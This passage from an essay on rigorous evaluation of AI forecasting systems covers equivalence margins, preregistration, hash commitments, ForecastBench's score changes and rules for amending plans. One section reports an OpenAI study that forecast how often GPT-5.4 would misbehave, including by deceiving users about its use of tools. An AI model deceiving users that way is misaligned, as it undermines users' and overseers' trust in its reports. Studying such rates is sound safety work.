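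The spring result has a 90% interval of about −4.3 to +1.8 points. It would show equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, so the margin has to be set before the outcomes are known. In summer the gap shrank to 0.26 points, but the p-value Wilson reports implies a wider 90% interval, from about −5.5 to +5.0, which would narrowly fail to show equivalence with a 5-point margin.

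Several claims of parity rest on the absence of a significant difference. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July without naming a margin, and readers cannot tell from its p-values how large a gap the data leave open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* inferred "a statistical dead heat" from a tournament of about fifty questions in which humans came first and second and an AI third. It then cited the standings of an unfinished tournament as confirmation. With fifty independent questions and σ = 0.15, a test would miss even a true gap of 0.05 about a third of the time.

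Alur and colleagues also call their system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, based on a p-value of 0.15. Their data support a more precise statement. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110 (lower is better). If the p-value is one-sided, the 90% interval for the system's lead runs from about −0.002 to +0.009. If it is two-sided, the interval is narrower. Either interval would fit within a margin of 0.01, had they set one beforehand. But this calculation assumes the questions are independent, and the test was a backtest in which an estimated 1.65% of search results contained leaked information.

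An equivalence margin should reflect differences users would notice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates a gap of 0.017 with about a year of progress in language models, so a margin that wide would treat a system about a year behind as equivalent. A stricter margin of 0.01 requires a large sample. With σ = 0.15, an evaluator needs about 1,930 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the two forecasters are equal. With 64 questions, the 90% interval would extend 0.031 on either side of the observed difference, so no result could show equivalence within 0.01.

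## Registering the plan and handling changes to it

Written rules protect a result only if readers can tell that the evaluator wrote them before knowing the outcomes. Preregistration provides that evidence with a dated public record of the hypotheses, grading rules and analysis. Medicine adopted it first. As Vaccaro recounts, the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now lists over half a million studies. Psychology followed after its replication crisis. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments, 97% of the originals had reported significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats found effects about half as large. Psychologists now register plans mainly on the Open Science Framework (OSF), which hosts more than 100,000, or on AsPredicted, which uses a short form.

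The evidence is mixed on whether preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro cites early evidence that they do. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) studied Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of them, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. But the journal's agreement to publish also removes the reward for a positive result, so we can't attribute the difference to the plan alone. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but not fewer positive results or smaller effects.

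One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A registered plan does little good unless someone compares it with the published report.

### Two protocols for research with language models

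Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents covers choices that a plan for human subjects would not need to cover. The last column of the table adapts the template to forecasting.

| Field | What Vaccaro asks for | In a forecasting evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and date of access | The same, plus whether the developer may update the system |
| Prompts | Full text, word for word | The same, plus search tools and any date filters |
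| Retries and limits | Maximum tokens, time limits, number of retries | The same, plus how many runs make up one forecast |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses | The same, plus the questions used for tuning |
| Primary outcome | The measure, the test and the decision rule | Score, baseline, test and date of the headline result |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refused or unreadable answers | The same, plus grounds for annulling a question |
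| Robustness checks | A full list beforehand, with every result reported | Alternative horizons, thresholds and scores |

The pilot history matters because a researcher could try fifteen prompts and register only the one that gave the desired result. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but a written statement makes the lie riskier. The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that a plan is more necessary when experiments are this cheap and quick.

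Some forecasting studies already record much of this. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) registered its procedure and analysis on OSF before testing 37 prompts on four models and 100 questions. It names the exact model versions, sets the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to zero, and does not repeat a query when a model refuses to answer.

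*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a second protocol. Anyone can run a released model before registering, so a registration can't show that the researcher hadn't already seen the result. Under the protocol, researchers finish the procedure on current models, register it with a definition of which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it isn't available when they register. Over the period studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

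The test used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-generated text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, when reviewers had no public chatbots to use. In the other, models chose which of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the second day's calories were no lower on average. The test covered 20 models with 11 configurations of prompts and settings. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

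| Task | False effects on one model | Gone on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 73% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, but six of them did not produce one on Grok.

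The two figures of about 73% have different explanations. On the food diaries, the 3-point margin is smaller than the noise, since a model guessing at random would get at least 53 of 100 pairs right about 31% of the time. About 24% of all usable results reached the mark, compared with 27% of those that followed a false effect. Passing once therefore barely changed a configuration's chance of passing again, as happens when the original result was luck. On the reviews, about 12% of all results passed, compared with 26% of those that followed a false effect. Some configurations seem to have had a bias that the next model shared, and the protocol can't remove that kind of bias.

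Using a newer model would not have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, and a researcher free to try different configurations could have found it.

Vaccaro's experiments treat models as participants, and Thomas and colleagues use models to label data. Neither proposal is about forecasting, but the parts about prompts, versions, retries and pilot history apply directly to a forecasting system. Waiting for a new model is unnecessary in a live evaluation because the outcomes don't exist yet, so an evaluator can register today's system and test it on next month's questions. In a backtest, waiting could make things worse, because a model with a later training cutoff is more likely to have learned the answers. The evaluator should tune on old questions, register the rules, and score the system on events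 that happen after registration.

### Proving when the plan was written

The simplest way to prove the plan's date is to post the full plan on a public registry, which records the date and keeps the original text. A public code release can do the same for the scoring program, but only if an independent host or archive records the date. In Git, the usual software for tracking versions of code, the date on a change comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. A digital signature proves who released the code but doesn't prove the date.

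Some material has to stay secret for a while, such as forecasts that other forecasters could copy before the deadline. A hash commitment fixes the material in advance without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches it. For example, the hash of the character 1 begins 6b86b273, and the hash of 0 begins 5feceb66.

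Suppose a system's forecast is "up", which it records as 1, and the developer publishes only the hash. Anyone can compute the hashes of 1 and 0 and see which one matches. Probabilities with two decimals are hardly safer, because there are only 101 of them. The developer therefore adds a long random string, known as a salt. The benchmark run by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov uses

commitment = hash(round number, all forecasts, salt)

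For a small evaluation, the procedure would be:

1. The developer writes a file that says "Round 12; question 1: 0.70; question 2: 0.15", followed by a salt of 32 random bytes.
2. Before the deadline, the developer sends the hash of this file to the evaluator, who posts it on a dated public page.
3. After the deadline, the developer publishes the file.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the posted string. If the developer had changed 0.15 to 0.25, the two would not match.

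Nechepurenko and Shuvalov store the commitments on a public blockchain, which dates them and prevents later edits. The evaluator also needs a rule for developers who never reveal their file, since they may have changed their minds about the forecast. If the evaluator gives every unrevealed forecast the worst possible score, developers have no reason to withhold one.

A hash proves that a file has not changed, but it doesn't show when the file was written unless someone independent recorded the date. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, tested whether a language model's reading of market notices improves forecasts of sudden price rises in Australia. They froze and hashed a plan on their own computers on 13 October 2026, froze a final version on 18 October and opened the test data on 20 October. But the test period had begun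 on 15 August, and all five price spikes in it were public before the first freeze. The team acknowledges that readers have to rely on its own records that nobody had looked at the data early.

Other recent papers have the same weakness. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) prints the full hash of its plan and the time it was frozen, to the second, but the code repository holding the plan is not public. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes its hashed plans as local records rather than entries in a third-party registry.

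A hash also can't show how many other plans exist. Suppose a developer with an unskilled system posts hashes of 20 plans, each with a different specification, and later reveals only one that worked. If the specifications are independent and each uses a 5% test, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, and the revealed plan will have a genuine early date. Thomas and colleagues note that registries offer some protection, because AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and OSF eventually makes every registration public. An evaluator can go further by accepting one plan per developer and publishing the number received. Grading rules rarely need to be secret, so it is better to post the text itself than its hash.

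Evaluators should lock fitted numbers as well as written rules. LiveMacroEval, a benchmark of economic estimates, weights sixteen indicators. Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights once, from the stock market's reaction to releases at 2,163 points in time between January 2010 and October 2025, and froze them before scoring any live outcome. If they had included the live months in the estimate, the outcomes being graded would have helped to set the weights. They had doubts about the pandemic months, when markets moved unusually far, but they kept the frozen weights for the main result and reported a version without those months as a check. A registered plan should include the values of such weights, because a description of the method can be consistent with several different sets of values.

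### A one-page plan

The plan below is for an imaginary system called Heron, which its developer wants to sell to clients who now rely on prediction-market prices. The evaluator posts the plan on a public registry on 4 January 2027.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Heron's average Brier score differs from that of the market price |
| System | Heron 2.1, with model versions, prompts and search settings in the attached files; no updates before the last round |
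| One forecast | Average of five runs; a failed run gets one retry; if all five fail, the forecast is 0.5 |
| Pilot history | The developer tried 14 prompts on 300 older questions and kept the best; all 14 scores are attached |
| Questions | Ten weekly rounds of 46, from 11 January to 15 March, drawn at random by the attached script from one named exchange; one question per event |
| Eligible questions | Yes-or-no markets priced between 10% and 90% that are due to close 28 to 32 days later |
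| Resolution | The exchange's official settlement; annulment only if the exchange cancels the market |
| Baseline | Midpoint of the best buying and selling offers at 12:00 UTC on the day of the forecast, which is also Heron's deadline |
| Primary score | Brier score, on the scale where always answering 0.5 gives 0.25 |
| Test | Paired difference with a 95% bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples of the questions |
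| Headline date | 30 April 2027; nobody computes scores earlier |
| Unsettled questions | Left out of the main result, then scored first as all "yes" and then as all "no" |
| Conclusion | "Better" or "worse" if the 95% interval excludes zero; "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies within ±0.02; otherwise "no difference shown" |
| Other results to report | Log loss, average score by round, and the result without sports questions |
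| Changes | Dated amendments that apply only to rounds not yet started |

The earlier power calculation gave 442 questions for a gap of 0.02, and using 460 allows for about 4% to be annulled. The same sample would give about a 75% chance of showing equivalence if Heron and the market were equally accurate.

Before posting the plan, the evaluator should run the whole scoring program on invented outcomes. This finds missing rules cheaply. A simulated tie or cancelled market, or a week in which the script finds only 40 eligible questions, will show whether the plan says what to do. (The plan above doesn't cover the last case. The evaluator would have to add, for example, that the shortfall carries over to the next round.)

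### How ForecastBench changed its score

A plan for one evaluation may last a few months, but a benchmark can run for years and will need changes. ForecastBench began with plain Brier scores. In October 2025 the institute switched to scores adjusted for difficulty, because newer models and the superforecasters had answered different questions. In March 2026 it changed the headline score again, to the Brier Index, which turned out not to be strictly proper.

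The second change did not affect the rankings, but it moved the projected date on which AI systems would match the superforecasters, as the figures from Bastani and colleagues and Kučinskas and colleagues show.

| Projection | Score | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| Before the March 2026 change | Adjusted Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
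| After the March 2026 change | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The last two projections used the same forecasts. The projected date moved because the Forecasting Research Institute fits a straight line to past progress, and a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve on the index. An improvement in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the index by 1.0 points, while one from 0.10 to 0.09 raises it by 1.6. If the Brier score improves steadily, the index rises faster over time, so a straight line fitted to its past values gives too late a date for matching the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues said that they had no strong evidence for preferring a straight line on either scale. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the earliest projected date and ten months before the latest, but within the intervals of all three projections.

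On market questions, the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, with the same forecasts and the same formula. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that the formula includes:

published index = (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty of all market questions)) × 100

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
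| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Sum | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' lead over the market | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Average difficulty rose by 37% as newer questions resolved. That lowered everyone's index and shrank the superforecasters' lead over the market without any change in their accuracy.

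Comparing such figures across dates can easily mislead readers. According to Good Judgment, the best AI system on market questions had an index of 75.8 in April. Someone who compared that with the superforecasters' 75.6 in August would think the AI had been ahead, but it trailed them by 4.5 points in April. With the same adjusted score, its index would have been about 71.8 in August. The institute could prevent this drift by fixing the average difficulty at one published value. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't depend on the average difficulty.

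The leaderboard's data file is also easy to misread, because its columns changed metric on 4 March 2026 but kept the same names. They held Brier scores, where lower is better, before that date and the Brier Index, where higher is better, from then on. A plot of the whole file shows the values jumping about a thousandfold.

The institute explained each change publicly and kept the old files, so Dominus could reconstruct what had happened. It has announced a new superforecaster round, updated database questions and questions about quantiles, all for autumn 2026, and their effects will be harder to separate because they will arrive together. Running some of the old questions alongside the new ones for several rounds would show how much of any jump in the scores came from the change in questions.

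### Rules for amendments

Four rules cover most changes to a plan or a benchmark:

1. Every version gets a number, a date and a reason, and the old versions stay online.
2. Each amendment states which forecasts and outcomes its authors had already seen.
3. A new rule applies only to questions that nobody has forecast yet. Questions already open or resolving keep the rules under which forecasters answered them.
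4. If the headline score changes, the evaluator publishes old and new scores side by side for all past results.

An error in the data or code may require an exception to the third rule. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI handled this well in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They made the forecasts by giving the model the openings of past conversations and grading its replies. As baselines, they used the previous model's rates and an estimate from deliberately difficult prompts.

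The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. On 20 April it registered new ones from an improved simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the team says nobody looked at the relevant data until the following day. It later found two mistakes in the registered baselines: an error in the estimates from difficult prompts, and a misbehaviour rate entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The team reports the result for all three versions.

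| Version | Had the team seen the outcomes? | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | No | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April | No | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | Yes | 0.657 | 0.047 |

Both corrections strengthened the baselines, making them harder for the team's own method to beat. Williams and colleagues still warn against calling the final 0.047 confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The table also shows that the forecasts registered before the release did not significantly beat either baseline, which a reader could not learn from the last row alone. The registry proves the date of the April amendment, but only the team can vouch that nobody had looked at the data by then.

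For smaller departures, a short comparison of plan and report is enough. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, includes one in an appendix. It lists what has stayed the same since the registration in March 2025, such as the dataset, the filters and the two main outcomes. It also notes that one method has been renamed, since readers could otherwise mistake it for a new one.

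### When the plan itself is wrong

Critics of preregistration object that it commits people to mistakes they notice later. Lin and colleagues' study contains two examples. When they trained the final model for forecasts an hour ahead, the part that used the market notices shrank to a single decision tree, so the first planned test compared two almost identical forecasts. They kept the test but recorded before opening the data that they expected no meaningful difference, and the Brier scores differed by only 0.09%. They had also written a sentence in advance attributing any gain in the 24-hour forecasts mainly to recalibration, which the paper had to include if the gain came more from calibration than from telling likely cases from unlikely ones. That condition was met, so the abstract includes the sentence, but it adds that a later check could not separate the two causes.

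These mistakes left the paper with one useless test and one awkward sentence, both of which readers can recognise as mistakes. Being free to drop them would have been riskier. Lin and colleagues made 44 amendments between the two freezes, many of them after seeing results on older data, and they added the 24-hour hypothesis because those results looked favourable. On the older data, the model's reading of the notices had lowered the Brier score by 1.65%. On the new data, the estimate was 0.37%, with an interval from −9.74% to 1.39%. With only five price spikes, the new result is inconclusive, but the paper can't present the earlier figure as confirmed.

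A plan can also include conditions for changing it. Vaccaro suggests rules of the form "if this happens, we will do that", such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. When something unforeseen goes wrong, the evaluator can report the planned result first, then the corrected one, and explain the difference. If Williams and colleagues had followed their plan exactly, they would have been left with a baseline they knew was wrong.

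The main alternative to registering a single specification is to report the result under every reasonable one, as Vaccaro did in her anchoring experiment. This has an advantage, because a single registered specification can be honest and still unrepresentative. If Islam and Mohammed had registered only the comparison on total sales, they would have reported that the company's baseline came second of 19, and nobody would have learned how badly it did on individual customers.

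But someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable. Suppose an evaluator compares systems A and B at three horizons with four scores each, making 12 specifications. A wins on all four scores at 7 and 30 days but on only one at 180 days, so it wins 9 of 12. If the evaluator drops the 180-day horizon because few questions have resolved, A wins all 8. If the evaluator drops the 7-day horizon as too easy, A wins 5 of 8. Thomas and colleagues reject this kind of robustness check as a safeguard because people can choose which checks to run and report as freely as they chose the original rules.

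Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of specifications, along with a rule for combining them. For a forecasting evaluation, it is simpler to register one primary specification and a short list of alternatives, and to publish all the results. The primary specification determines the headline result, and the alternatives show how much that result depends on the grading rules. When the outcomes are already public, as in most backtests, registration proves little, and a full table of specifications is better. The table should include every horizon, threshold and score in the stored data, so that the evaluator has as little as possible to select.
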